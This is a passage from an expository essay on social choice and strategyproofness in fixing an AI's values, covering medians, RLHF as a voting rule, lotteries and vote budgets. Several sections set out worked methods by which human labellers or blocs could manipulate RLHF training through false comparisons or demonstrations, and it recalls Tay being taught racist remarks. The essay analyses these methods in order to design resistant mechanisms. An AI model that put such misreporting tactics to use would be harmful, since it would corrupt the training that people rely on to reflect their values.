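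Organisers can protect minorities in this way without encouraging exaggeration. For the original five people, they could add four fixed ballots at 2, 4, 6 and 8, then take the median of all nine. The result is 5, the same as the average when all five people answer strategically. Renault and Trannoy prove that the two results always coincide if everyone has equal weight and the fixed ballots are evenly spaced. This is an example of the revelation principle, since the rule builds in the effect of people's exaggeration and they can answer honestly. For the 51 and the 49, the method gives 4.9.

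The survey *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (2022) describes the rule with fixed ballots as an approximation to the average of people's true ideals. The approximation can be rough. If five people's ideals are 1, 2, 3, 9 and 10, the rule gives 4, while their average is 5 and their median is 3.

None of these medians depends on how strongly people feel. Suppose the people at 2, 4 and 5 each lose 1 unit of utility for every point between their ideal and the result, and the people at 7 and 10 each lose 10 units per point. The median is still 5, which gives a total loss of 3 + 1 + 0 + 20 + 50 = 74, while a setting of 7 would give only 5 + 3 + 2 + 0 + 30 = 40. Weighting reports by how strongly people say they feel would not solve the problem, because everyone would have a reason to claim the strongest possible feelings.

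### Averages and medians in the laboratory

Louis, Núñez and Xefteris (2019), in *Trimming extreme opinions in preference aggregation*, tested all three rules on groups of five. Participants exaggerated heavily under both the plain average and the Olympic mean, and answered more sincerely under the median. People with extreme ideals exaggerated slightly less under the Olympic mean than under the plain average, but not enough to make the outcomes more moderate. These findings fit the paper's theory, which predicts that when groups can coordinate, nearly everyone will report an extreme unless the organisers discard every report but the median.

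Medians are harder to use when several quantities must add up to a fixed total. In *Mean versus Median Voting in Multi-Dimensional Budget Allocation Problems* (Puppe and Rollmann, 2021), 120 people in groups of five divided 100 units of money among three projects. The medians for the three projects need not add up to 100, so the researchers scaled them up or down until they did. This scaling makes it possible to gain by misreporting. With one set of preferences, honest reporting gave the projects 12.5, 12.5 and 75. One participant wanted 20, 20 and 60, and could have got that by reporting 35, 35 and 30.

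None of the participants in that position found the trick. Under the average, people often reported extremes, at least where it was easy to see that this would help. The scaled median also produced higher total welfare, but participants often misreported under it too, even when honesty would have served them just as well. The scaled median was hard to manipulate partly because the calculation was difficult. That is a weak safeguard for a permanent decision, because people would have far more reason to look for a profitable lie and could ask an AI to find one.

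### Training on comparisons

Developers rarely ask people to choose a number on a scale. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), *labellers* see two responses to the same prompt and choose the better one. Developers train a reward model to predict these choices, then train the AI to produce responses that the reward model scores highly.

Halpern, Micha and colleagues explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) that this procedure amounts to a voting rule when labellers disagree. With unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible reward model, it ranks responses by how often people prefer them to a randomly drawn alternative. This is equivalent to the Borda count, which awards points by rank.

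Suppose five labellers compare every pair among three responses. Three of them rank A > B > C, and two rank B > A > C. A wins 8 of its 10 comparisons, B wins 7 and C wins none, so training favours A. If the two labellers who prefer B falsely claim to prefer C to A, A wins only 6 comparisons while B still wins 7, so training favours B. Their false answers reverse the order of A and B, even though they compared those two truthfully.

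Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) modelled this problem mathematically in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. In the model, k labellers judge responses by d features, such as accuracy or warmth. Each labeller has a private weight for every feature, and a response's value to her is the weighted sum of its feature scores. She compares n pairs of responses, and can misreport by answering as though she had different weights. The goal is to find the behaviour that maximises the labellers' total welfare.

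The model estimates how strongly a labeller prefers a response from how consistently she picks it. It assumes that she picks a response worth 1 unit more to her than the alternative about 73% of the time, and one worth 3 units more about 95% of the time. She can therefore exaggerate a mild preference by never choosing against it. A careful labeller who does this would appear to have a strong preference even if she didn't mean to mislead anyone. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) finds that training becomes strategyproof in the limiting case where only the direction of each answer counts.

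### How one labeller can ruin the result

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that a single strategic labeller can destroy almost all total welfare under an existing method that adds up everyone's estimated weights. In an invented example, ten labellers care only about accuracy, and each gives it a weight of 0.1. An eleventh cares only about mentions of his football club and gives them a weight of 1, the largest the method allows. The AI can give one of two responses.

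| Feature | Score of response A | Score of response B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 9.9 | 0 |
| Mentions of the club | 0 | 0.1 |
| Semicolons | 0 | 10 |

If everyone is honest, A is worth 10 × 0.1 × 9.9 = 9.9 in total and B is worth 0.1, so the method chooses A. Nobody cares about semicolons, but if the football fan answers as though they were all that mattered to him, B appears to be worth 10 and the method chooses it. He gains 0.1 and the others lose 9.9.

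This is a worst case, which depends on ten people honestly reporting weak preferences while one person reports the strongest preference allowed. If the ten had also claimed the maximum weight for accuracy, A would have scored 99 and the fan would have failed. Labellers who expected others to exaggerate would therefore have a reason to do the same in self-defence, as the five people did under the average.

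Kleine Buening and colleagues show that labellers can also manipulate a method designed to make the worst-off labeller as well off as possible. A labeller can falsely report that the response others prefer is worth nothing to her.

These results come from mathematical models and do not show how often real labellers answer strategically. Even when a labeller isn't being strategic, her answers may be a poor guide to her values. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed labellers whose answers were highly inconsistent from two datasets. This reversed the majority's judgement of whether something was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. Removing such labellers before an AI's values are fixed could eliminate careless answers, but it might also give strategic labellers more influence, since someone who follows a plan can be perfectly consistent.

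### The price of exact strategyproofness

A strategyproof training method would remove the football fan's incentive to misreport, but Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that no such method can guarantee more than 1/k of the best possible total welfare, where k is the number of labellers. With 100 labellers, the guarantee is at most 1%.

The proof turns an election into a training problem. Each candidate becomes a possible response with its own feature, and each voter becomes a labeller who values her first choice at 1, her second at almost 1 and the rest at almost 0. A strategyproof training method would therefore also be a strategyproof voting rule. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, it must either always choose the same labeller's first choice or have at most two responses that it can ever choose.

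Suppose the method always chooses the response that Ana, one of 100 labellers, likes best. She likes response A best and B almost as much, while the other 99 like B best and A least. The method chooses A, whose total value to the labellers is about 1, even though B's is almost 100. A method that always chooses between the same two responses can do even worse, because both may be almost worthless to everybody.

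Adding randomness does not remove the limit. Suppose each of k labellers has a different favourite, but all have the same second choice. That second choice is worth almost k in total, while each favourite is worth only about 1. A method that draws a labeller at random and adopts her favourite would never choose the shared second choice.

Like the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, this result concerns the worst case and allows any preferences. If labellers mostly agree, following one of them may lose very little. A method can also have stronger guarantees if the possible preferences or behaviours are limited in some way, as the median does when preferences are single-peaked.

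### The Pessimistic Median

Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a method that gives up exact strategyproofness in exchange for higher welfare. Its full name is Pessimistic Median of MLEs, where an MLE, or maximum likelihood estimate, is the set of weights that makes a labeller's answers most probable. It has four steps:

1. Estimate each labeller's weights from her n comparisons.
2. Draw a region around each estimate that very probably contains the weights she is reporting.
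3. Take the median weight for each feature, and repeat this for every combination of weights within the labellers' regions. This gives a range of possible medians.
4. Work out how well each possible behaviour would do under the least favourable of these medians, and choose the behaviour that does best.

In the semicolon example, ten of the eleven labellers give semicolons a weight of zero. The median is therefore zero whatever the football fan reports, so his trick fails.

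The method's guarantee rests on the strong assumption that the AI can vary each feature independently. The best behaviour then has as much as possible of every feature with a positive median weight and as little as possible of every feature with a negative one, so only the sign of each median matters. If a labeller wants more of a feature whose median weight is negative, her own weight is already positive, and exaggerating it does not change the median. But real features often conflict. A response cannot be both as detailed and as brief as possible. The model also assumes that more of a feature is always better or always worse, so it cannot directly represent a person who wants moderate frankness.

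If labellers could report their weights directly, the method would be exactly strategyproof under this assumption. Estimating the weights from comparisons leaves a small incentive to misreport, because the estimates contain errors. Suppose a labeller slightly favours frankness and, answering honestly, would pick the franker response 52% of the time. In 100 comparisons, she has about a 31% chance of picking it fewer than 50 times, which would make her look like an opponent of frankness. She can prevent this by picking it every time. With 10,000 comparisons, the chance falls to about 1 in 30,000, so she has little reason to misreport.

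The gain that remains possible, ε, is at most of the order of

κ√(d/n),

where d is the number of features and n is the number of comparisons each labeller makes. The symbol κ (kappa) measures how badly her comparisons cover the behaviours that the AI might adopt. It is large if, for instance, she hardly ever sees two responses that differ in frankness. She cannot affect κ herself, because it depends on the pairs she is shown and not on her answers. The bound holds with high probability, and the full formula also contains a constant and a term that grows very slowly with the number of labellers.

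There is also a limit on how much total welfare the method can lose. One part of that limit shrinks as more labellers take part, and the other grows in proportion to k√(d/n). If the number of labellers doubled, each would have to make four times as many comparisons to keep the second part constant. A survey of billions of people could not collect that many comparisons from each person, though the true loss may be much smaller than the limit.

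The claim that the first part shrinks relies on the median weight approaching the average weight as more labellers take part. This is reasonable if preferences are spread evenly around their average, but not if a minority cares much more than everyone else. Suppose 60% of labellers give a feature a weight of −1 and 40% give it a weight of +10. The average is 3.4, but the median is −1 no matter how many people take part.

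### What a freeze does to a small incentive

A freeze multiplies a possible yearly gain of ε by D. Suppose ε is 0.05 when each labeller makes 100 comparisons, and a labeller loses 0.1 by answering falsely. If the training stays in effect for one year, she gains at most 0.05 by misreporting, so it can't be worthwhile. If it is permanent and D = 20, she could gain up to 1, ten times what she loses.

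More data can restore the protection, but slowly, because ε falls in proportion to 1/√n. To reduce εD to 0.1, the organisers would need 100 times as many comparisons, or 10,000 from each labeller. To make the frozen incentive as small as the original yearly one, they would need D² times as many, or 40,000 from each labeller. At one comparison a minute, that is about 670 hours of work per person. For someone patient enough to have a horizon factor of 100, they would need a million comparisons. Organisers could instead choose more informative pairs, which would reduce κ, or ask about fewer features, which would reduce d but leave out more of people's values.

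An exact guarantee needs no such adjustment, but it depends on its assumptions. If people's preferences are not quite single-peaked, or if the AI can't vary its features independently, an exactly strategyproof method may become only approximately strategyproof, and permanence then multiplies any remaining gain from misreporting.

Organisers may also underestimate ε. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) reviews mechanisms that developers train with machine learning instead of deriving them by proof. To test one, developers typically have a computer search for the most profitable lie. If the search is too weak, a manipulable mechanism can look safe. Participants in a permanent vote would have strong reason to search harder than the developers did.

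The Pessimistic Median's guarantee also holds only for labellers who act alone. The method decides each feature by the sign of its median, so two minorities could trade support on different features, as Ana and Ben did when each voted for the other's rule.

### Learning from behaviour

An AI could try to learn people's values by watching what they do, but people who know it is watching can change their behaviour to influence what it learns. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020) analyses an early version of this problem, in which an AI watches several people perform a task and then acts to maximise the sum of their rewards. One common technique matches the AI's behaviour to the average of the demonstrations on each feature, so it encourages people to exaggerate, as any other average does.

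Suppose the five people show their preferred level of frankness by using an adjustable assistant. To bring the average up to 7, the person who wants 7 would have to demonstrate (5 × 7) − (2 + 4 + 5 + 10) = 14. The scale stops at 10, so she demonstrates 10. Fickinger and colleagues found an algorithm that quickly computes the best false demonstration even for tasks with many steps, so the difficulty of the calculation offers little protection against false demonstrations. They also point to Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 and that learned from its users. Within 24 hours, pranksters had taught it to make racist remarks.

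Their remedy was to learn from demonstrations whose results matter to the people who give them. A cook who has to eat the meal she prepares has a reason to make something she likes, even if a robot is watching. Let β be the weight a person gives to the direct results of her demonstration, relative to the results of the AI's later actions. If each action is worth a whole number of units from 0 to M, honesty is her best strategy whenever β is greater than M. Smaller values of β also help. In a plurality vote with three voters and three options, a voter could gain by misreporting for a third of possible preferences when β = 0, but for only a ninth when β = 1.

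A freeze weakens this remedy because the AI's later behaviour counts D times as much, which raises the threshold for guaranteed honesty from M to DM. Suppose the person who wants a frankness of 7 must live for a year with the setting she demonstrates. If she demonstrates 10, she loses 3 units of utility and raises the average by 0.6. That isn't worthwhile if the AI uses the result for only a year, but it is if the result is permanent, because she then gains 0.6 × 20 = 12.

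In groups of more than 20 people, the sacrifice deters individuals, because one person's total gain is 60/n, which is less than the 3 she gives up. It deters blocs less well. If a share s of the population wants 7 but demonstrates 10, each member gains 3s a year, or 60s in total. This is worth the sacrifice for every member if s is more than 5%, though each would rather leave the sacrifice to the others. If the result lasted only one year, it would never be worth the sacrifice.

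Kleine Buening and colleagues describe a 2024 method by Hao and Duan that aims to keep feedback reliable by collecting it in rounds and giving more weight to labellers who prove accurate. The method relies on labellers losing influence in later rounds if they misreport, so it would not deter misreporting in the last round before the AI's values are fixed. Accuracy is also hard to define when people disagree about values.

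*Users as Annotators* (2025) is about ordinary users, whom developers cannot screen or test as they can paid labellers. Users compare responses from two models, one known to be better, and the method treats a preference for the better model's responses as a sign of careful judgement. A strategic user could pass this test by choosing carefully on everyday questions and answering falsely only on the contested ones.

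Records of how people behaved before anyone proposed a freeze would be much harder to fake. Fickinger and colleagues note that Tay learned from people who knew they could manipulate it, not from existing chat logs. But old logs would show what people asked of the AI systems they had at the time, which may reveal little about what they would want a far more powerful system to serve. The logs would also leave out anyone who had never used an AI system. Once people knew that organisers might use logs this way, they could start to misrepresent what they want in everyday conversations too.

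## Choosing by lot and settling each question separately

A lottery can make honest answers the best strategy even for people who know exactly how organisers will use them. In a *random dictatorship*, everyone writes their favourite outcome on a ballot. The organisers then draw one ballot at random and adopt the outcome on it.

### Why honesty is best in a random draw

A person's ballot has no effect unless the organisers draw it. If they do, that ballot alone settles the matter, so she should name the outcome she likes best. She doesn't need to guess how others will vote.

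In the nine-voter example, honest ballots give A and B a 4 in 9 chance each and C a 1 in 9 chance. If C's only supporter names B instead, she shifts a 1 in 9 chance from C, which is worth 1 a year to her, to B, which is worth 0.4. Her expected loss is 0.6/9, or about 0.07 a year. A freeze multiplies this loss by the horizon factor, D = 20, to about 1.3, so permanence gives her a stronger reason to be honest.

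The organisers must adopt whatever they draw. If a majority could demand a new draw whenever it disliked the result, someone whose favourite it would reject would do better to name a compromise it would accept. Making the draw final removes this reason to misreport, much as finality removed the hope of a better offer after a no vote.

### Gibbard's theorem for lotteries

In *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, Gibbard (1977) asked which lottery rules are strategyproof. In the rules he studied, voters rank a fixed list of options, and their rankings determine each option's chance of winning. A voter manipulates such a rule if a false ranking raises her expected utility.

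Random dictatorship passes this test. So does a rule under which the organisers draw two options at random and use the rankings to hold a majority vote between them. A false ranking can change the winner under this rule only if it reverses the voter's order of those two options, and she then gets the one she likes less. In the nine-voter example, B would beat both A and C, and A would beat C, so B would have a 2/3 chance of winning and A a 1/3 chance.

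Gibbard proved that every strategyproof lottery rule is a random mixture of simpler rules, each of which either depends on one voter's ranking alone or can choose only between two fixed options. A rule that draws two options at random and lets voters choose between them can easily produce an outcome that nobody wants. If only ten of 1,000 options have any supporters, both of the options drawn will be unwanted about 98% of the time. If there are at least three options and a rule must never choose one that everyone ranks below some other option, the only strategyproof rules left are random dictatorships, which draw one voter at random and pick that voter's top choice. If the rule must also treat all voters alike, each voter must have the same chance of being drawn, as Brandt, Lederer and Suksompong (2022) explain in *Incentives in Social Decision Schemes with Pairwise Comparison Preferences*.

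Gibbard called such mixtures "grossly defective" as a way for a community to make decisions. He objected to their outcomes, not to their effect on honesty.

### Compromise and strength of feeling

Suppose 60 people each gain 1 unit of utility from X and nothing from Y, while 40 people each gain 5 from Y and nothing from X. Under a random dictatorship, X wins 60% of the time, so total welfare averages (0.6 × 60) + (0.4 × 200) = 116. The table also includes a compromise, Z, which everyone likes almost as much as their favourite.

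| Outcome | Gain to each of the 60 | Gain to each of the 40 | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 0 | 60 |
| Y | 0 | 5 | 200 |
| Random dictatorship | 0.6 | 2 | 116 |
| Fair coin between X and Y | 0.5 | 2.5 | 130 |
| Z | 0.9 | 4.5 | 234 |

A majority vote would choose X, so the lottery does almost twice as well. It still falls short of the 200 units available from Y by 84 on average, because it ignores how strongly the 40 feel, and a coin toss between X and Y would do better in this case.

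Everyone would also prefer Z to the lottery, but the lottery never chooses Z because it is nobody's favourite. Gibbard proved that with at least three options, any strategyproof rule will sometimes produce a lottery when everyone would prefer something else, unless the rule makes one voter an outright dictator.

Random dictatorship guarantees a minimum share of the highest possible total value. Each of k people has a 1/k chance of getting her favourite outcome, which is worth at least as much to her as the outcome with the highest total. If no outcome has negative value for anyone, the lottery therefore achieves, on average, at least 1/k of the highest total. This matches the limit that Kleine Buening and colleagues proved for strategyproof training, so no strategyproof method can guarantee more.

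### Measuring an AI's impact

Permanently fixing a powerful AI's values to those of one person drawn at random would be alarming. Zachary Wojtowicz, Michelle Si, Finale Doshi-Velez and Ariel Procaccia describe an alternative in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, a mathematical analysis from August 2026.

In their model, an AI faces many questions, each with two possible answers that differ in their features. A person's benefit from an answer is a weighted sum of its features. The AI may answer the same question differently on different occasions. Its benefit to a person counts as zero if it does no better for her than answering every question by coin toss.

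Suppose the features are frankness and warmth, and two questions come up equally often. On the first question, answer A scores 2 more than answer B for frankness and 1 less for warmth. The AI picks A with probability 0.8, which is 0.3 more than a coin toss would, so it adds 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 of frankness and removes 0.3 of warmth. On the second question, A scores 2 more than B for warmth and the same for frankness. The AI picks A with probability 0.6, which adds 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 of warmth.

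The AI's average *impact* over the two questions is +0.3 for frankness and −0.05 for warmth. A person with a weight of 1 on frankness and 2 on warmth gets a benefit of 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2. If her weight on warmth were 10 instead, her benefit would be 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2, which is worse than a coin toss.

The impact has only one number per feature, however many internal settings the AI has, but these numbers are enough to calculate everyone's benefit. If two models have different impacts, some other model has an impact exactly halfway between them.

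### Voting on each question by direction

Wojtowicz and colleagues use this model to study *voting by issues*. Each person's report counts only as a vote for one of two answers to each question, so claiming to feel strongly has no effect. An extra vote for an answer must never make the AI less likely to give it, and a unanimous vote must settle the question. Within those limits, the organisers could follow the majority on each question, or have the AI give each answer in proportion to its share of the vote.

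Every such rule is strategyproof. A person's total benefit is a sum with one term for each question, and her vote on a question affects only that question's term. Always voting for the answer she prefers maximises every term, and therefore the total.

This does not contradict Gibbard's theorem, which assumes that people may rank the possible outcomes in any order. Here, a person's preferences about the AI's overall behaviour must be the sum of her preferences about the separate answers. That excludes the voter who wanted an AI to volunteer every medical risk only if it first asked patients how much they wanted to know. Organisers could combine both rules into a single question for her, but it would have four possible answers, so a simple vote between two options would no longer settle it.

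### One fixed model in place of a draw

If an AI gives each answer in proportion to its share of the vote, the average effect is the same as drawing a person at random and giving that person's answer, whether the AI draws a new person for each question or uses the same person for all of them.

Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a single fixed model can reproduce this result without a draw. Each person has an ideal impact, and the average impact of a random dictatorship is a blend of these ideals. A model with that blended impact exists, and it gives each person the same expected benefit as the lottery. The exception is a blend at the edge of what models can achieve. If everyone agreed on every question, for example, the model would have to give the agreed answers with complete certainty, which it could approach but never reach.

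This method doesn't require the AI to follow one person's values forever. Suppose the gains from X and Y in the earlier example recur every year and D = 20. A single permanent draw gives each of the 40 people who want Y a 40% chance of 100 units and a 60% chance of nothing. A fixed model that acts on their view 40% of the time gives each of them about 40 units without that risk. People have the same incentive to be honest in both cases.

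Blending is dangerous when an action cannot be undone. Suppose 1% of people want an AI to release a technology that nobody could withdraw, and the AI has a 1% chance of following their wishes on each occasion. After 100 occasions, the chance that it has released the technology is about 63%. The model leaves out such cases because it treats the benefit of each answer as independent of earlier answers.

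The right settings for the fixed model also depend on how often each question will come up. Wojtowicz and colleagues acknowledge that designers may not know this, and in a permanent freeze they could not know it, because people would eventually ask about technologies nobody had imagined when the values were recorded. The model only has to match the lottery's overall impact, not the vote on each question, so a change in the mix of questions could favour some people over others. Organisers could instead store everyone's values and draw a person for each new question, but only if the records were detailed enough to show how that person would answer.

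### Losses in four sets of human choices

Wojtowicz and colleagues estimated how much welfare would be lost under a random dictatorship, using choices people had already made in four settings. They fitted a set of weights to each person's choices. They then compared total welfare under an equal-chance lottery with the highest total any model could achieve, counting a coin toss as zero.

| People chose between | Average gap between majority and minority | Welfare lost under the lottery |
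|---|---|---|
| Two patients who needed a kidney | 66 points | 15.7% |
| Two responses from a language model | 60 points | 26.0% |
| Two recipients of donated food | 52 points | 31.0% |
| Two groups of characters in a trolley problem | 41 points | 41.8% |

The lottery lost less where people agreed more. Of the four datasets, the one on language-model responses is closest to a survey about an AI's values, and it included 2,387 annotators. The food figure is less reliable because it comes from only 19 people, who each made 45 choices. The trolley figure is also less reliable because, in a sample of 200 people, the fitted weights correctly predicted only 60% of the choices that the researchers had held back, compared with 88% for kidneys.

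These calculations assume that people's past choices were honest, so they measure how much welfare the lottery loses but not how it affects honesty. If the same pattern held after an AI's values were fixed permanently, the lottery would lose a similar share of welfare every year, and nobody could switch to a better method.

In the language-model data, the lottery, ordinary pooled training and the model with the highest total welfare each left some annotators worse off than coin tosses would have. Wojtowicz and colleagues also describe models that guarantee everyone a minimum benefit by giving extra weight to people who would otherwise fall below it. They do not prove that this method is strategyproof, and it could encourage people to overstate how badly an AI would hurt them.

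The losses in the four datasets were moderate, but Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that, whatever chance the lottery gives each person, some set of preferences would leave it with an arbitrarily small fraction of the best total. In an invented example, Ana gains 101 if an AI answers yes to one question and 99 if it answers yes to another. Ben loses 99 from the first yes and 101 from the second. Ana's favourite is yes to both and Ben's is no to both. Either is worth zero in total, the same as tossing coins, because their strong disagreements cancel out. Yes to the first and no to the second would be worth 2, but a lottery between Ana and Ben never produces that because it always picks one person's favourite.

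The loss is larger in absolute terms when a minority feels much more strongly than the majority. In the example with 60 and 40 people, Y is worth 70 more than a coin toss between X and Y, while the lottery is worth 14 less. The guarantee of 1/k still holds because it is based on each person's gains measured from zero, not from the result of a coin toss.

### When pooled training is strategyproof

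Ordinary RLHF pools labellers' comparisons without recording who made them. Wojtowicz and colleagues find that this is strategyproof when labels are noiseless, meaning each labeller always picks the response her reported weights favour. Training then amounts to voting by issues. If each labeller also supplies the same share of the labels on every question, it becomes a random dictatorship. However, Kleine Buening and colleagues found that existing methods can be manipulated.

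The two papers analyse different methods, and labellers can lie in different ways in each. Kleine Buening and colleagues studied Pessimistic Social Welfare and MaxMin-RLHF, which use estimates of how strongly people feel, so a labeller can misstate the strength of her preferences. With noiseless labels, everyone's preferences appear equally strong, so a labeller can lie only about which response she prefers.

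When labels are noisy, labellers can gain by exaggerating in pooled training too. A labeller who would honestly pick a response 60% of the time, 10 points above chance, gets five times as much influence on that question by always picking it. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a labeller can always gain by exaggerating a little more. If everyone exaggerated as much as possible, the result would approach the one that noiseless labels produce. Organisers could get that result without exaggeration by asking people only which response they prefer and counting each answer once, which is another use of the revelation principle.

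Even when labels are noiseless, developers who push an AI towards its highest-scoring responses cannot rely on the guarantee. In the earlier example with responses A, B and C, two labellers who preferred B made it win by falsely claiming to prefer C to A. This works if developers train the AI always to give the highest-scoring response. Wojtowicz and colleagues assume instead that the AI will choose between pairs of responses, in the same mix that the labellers saw. The two labellers would then gain when the AI chose between A and B, but lose more when it chose between A and C.

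### Maximal lotteries

In *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) propose a different lottery for training AI. A *maximal lottery* gives each option a chance of being chosen, set so that no other lottery would beat it on average in a majority vote between an option drawn from each. If one option beats every other head to head, it wins for certain. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A by equal margins, each has a one-in-three chance.

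They tested the idea by training a small language model on five voters' invented colour preferences. Three voters ranked blue first, red second and green third, and two ranked red first, green second and blue third. Standard RLHF produced a model that almost always answered red, while a method that approximates a maximal lottery produced one that almost always answered blue, the majority's favourite.

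Maximal lotteries are not strategyproof, however. Suppose Ana ranks A > B > C, Ben ranks B > A > C and Cara ranks C > A > B. A beats each of the others by two votes to one, so it wins for certain. If Ben falsely ranks B > C > A, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, and the lottery gives each option a one in three chance. If Ben values B at 1, A at 0.1 and C at 0, his expected utility rises from 0.1 to about 0.37, and freezing the result permanently would multiply that gain.

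Brandt, Lederer and Suksompong prove more generally that, with four or more options, no strategyproof rule can always choose the head-to-head winner when there is one. This holds even if voters judge two lotteries only by which is more likely to give them the better outcome.

Choosing the head-to-head winner is strategyproof if such a winner always exists and the number of voters is odd, as Brandt, Lederer and Tausch (2023) show in *Strategyproof Social Decision Schemes on Super Condorcet Domains*. They cite evidence that real elections usually have a head-to-head winner. But the guarantee requires one in every set of reports that people might submit, including false ones. Ben, for example, gained by creating a circle that did not exist in people's true preferences.

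### Who enters the draw and who writes the questions

A random dictatorship limits what an organised bloc can achieve. A bloc with 14% of the ballots has a 14% chance of having one of them drawn, whatever its members write. If they share a favourite, they can do no better than name it, which they would have done without organising. The Hugo slates, by contrast, turned a minority of votes into most of the places on the shortlist.

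People with different favourites can still gain by cooperating. In the example with 100 people, one supporter of X and one supporter of Y could both name Z, which would raise the X supporter's expected gain by 0.008 and the Y supporter's by 0.04. Each could do slightly better by secretly naming their own favourite while the other names Z.

Such agreements can also hurt others. When Ana and Ben traded votes on their two rules for an AI, majority voting left each of them 4 better off and Cara 2 worse off. If the AI instead followed each person's view a third of the time, the same trade would still hurt Cara, but less. She would be about 0.7 worse off, and Ana and Ben would each be about 1.3 better off. Brandt, Lederer and Tausch prove that, for most ranges of preferences wider than those that guarantee a head-to-head winner, only an outright dictatorship stops every group from gaining by misreporting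 together.

Since a bloc cannot make its ballots count for more, its best strategy is to add ballots. If 200 recruits join 1,000 voters, there is a one-in-six chance that the ballot drawn will be a recruit's. Every recruit improves the bloc's odds, whereas under majority voting recruits matter only if they change the result. A draw with a permanent result would give every faction a reason to register supporters, and would reward anyone who could enter under several false names. Somebody would also have to decide whether children could take part, and later generations would have no ballots.

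Wojtowicz and colleagues note that the power to set people's chances in the lottery is considerable, and that ordinary RLHF already sets them through the choice of labellers. Maura-Rivero and colleagues similarly compare a language model trained only to predict text to a random dictatorship in which each writer's chance depends on how much of the training text that person wrote. People who expected a freeze might therefore try to gain influence by publishing more.

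It also matters who chooses which questions each person answers. Suppose 1,000 people each answer ten of 100 questions. If the organisers assign the questions at random, a bloc of 50 supplies about 5% of the answers to each one. If people may choose, the bloc can increase its share on some questions without answering any of them falsely. If its members all pick the same ten while everyone else picks at random, they supply 50 of about 145 answers to each of those ten, or 34%.

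Whoever writes the questions decides which answers people can choose. Organisers could let people write their own answers, but if one person in a million would write rules that harmed everyone else, a single draw would have a one in a million chance of making those rules permanent. An AI that drew a new person for each of a billion questions would follow such people on about 1,000 of them. Organisers could exclude dangerous answers beforehand, but the people who decided what counted as dangerous would then have more influence than any voter.

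## Limited budgets of votes and payments for influence

Majority votes and random draws can keep people honest about which option they prefer, but they don't measure how strongly people feel. Asking people how much they care would encourage them to exaggerate. To discourage this, organisers could limit how many strong claims each person can make across many questions, or charge money for influence.

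### Linking decisions

*Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions* (Jackson and Sonnenschein, 2005) begins with two people who must choose between options a and b. Each person prefers one option either weakly (by 1 unit) or strongly (by 2 units), and the four possible preferences are equally likely. When the two disagree, the one who cares more should win. But if asked, both will claim to care strongly, so the best available method is an ordinary vote, with a coin toss to break ties.

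Now suppose that Ana and Ben face two such questions.

| Question | Ana prefers | Ben prefers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | b, by 2 | a, by 1 |
| 2 | b, by 1 | a, by 2 |

Separate votes would tie on both questions. Coin tosses might then give Ben the first question and Ana the second, although both would prefer the reverse. The *linking mechanism* instead requires each of them to call one preference strong and the other weak. The stronger claim wins, and a coin toss settles equal claims. If both are honest, Ana wins the first question and Ben the second, which is worth 2 to each. If Ben is honest but Ana falsely calls her preference on the second question strong, she has to call her preference on the first weak, and coin tosses settle both questions. Her expected value is then only (2 + 1)/2 = 1.5.

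Somebody who feels strongly about both questions has to call one of those preferences weak, so the mechanism can still pick the wrong option. In an extended version of the paper, Jackson and Sonnenschein (2004) calculate how often it does. When the two people disagree and one cares more, an ordinary vote picks the wrong option half the time, and linking two questions reduces this to a quarter.

Linking more questions further reduces the share of preferences a person would have to mislabel. With 100 questions and 50 strong claims, it would be about four preferences on average, or 4%. With 10,000 questions, it would be about 40, or 0.4%. Linking just a few questions can bring most of the gain. In another of their examples, two people divide objects, each of which is worth either 1 or 10 to each person. Tossing a coin for each object produces an average benefit of 5.5 per object. The best possible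 linking mechanism produces 7.19 with two objects and 7.69 with six, close to the maximum of 7.75.

### The linking theorem and its correction

The general theorem concerns K separate copies of the same decision, which may involve any number of people and options. Organisers choose a rule they would like to apply to people's true preferences. The rule must be efficient, meaning no other rule would raise anyone's expected benefit without lowering someone else's. Each person reports a preference for every copy and must report each kind of preference in proportion to its known probability.

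Jackson and Sonnenschein prove that this mechanism has an equilibrium in which everyone is as truthful as the budget allows. As K grows, the chance of a wrong decision on any question and the most that a group could gain by misreporting together both fall towards zero. The welfare loss is at most of order 1/√K. Anyone who is approximately truthful gets nearly the intended benefit, whatever the others do. The equilibrium is exact, but the results are only approximately right. The mechanism is also not strategyproof. For example, if Ana knew that Ben agreed with her about question 1, she could save her strong claim for question 2.

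*Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007)* (Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel, 2022) corrected an error in the published paper, which had defined an approximately truthful person as one who tells as few lies as the budget allows. Suppose someone must report preferences A, B and C once each, but her true preferences on three questions are A, A and B. She could meet the budget with one lie by reporting A, C and B. But if the outcome ranked highest under C would be terrible for her on the second question, she will prefer to report A, B and C, which contains two lies. The corrected definition allows up to m − 1 times the minimum number of lies, where m is the number of possible preferences. The share of lies still falls to zero as K grows, so the theorem holds with the new definition.

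### Budgets in the laboratory and under a freeze

Engelmann and Grimm (2006), in *Overcoming Incentive Constraints?*, tested the mechanism on pairs of people who always disagreed. Each participant privately learned whether winning would earn them 30 or 60 pence, then claimed a weak or a strong preference. Without a budget, people with weak preferences admitted it only 7.0% of the time. When they could claim a strong preference at most 20 times in 40 rounds, they admitted it 85.7% of the time. Efficiency, which would be 50% if everyone always exaggerated and 100% if everyone were honest, rose from 52.4% to 87.2%. Each condition had only 24 participants, but the difference is very large.

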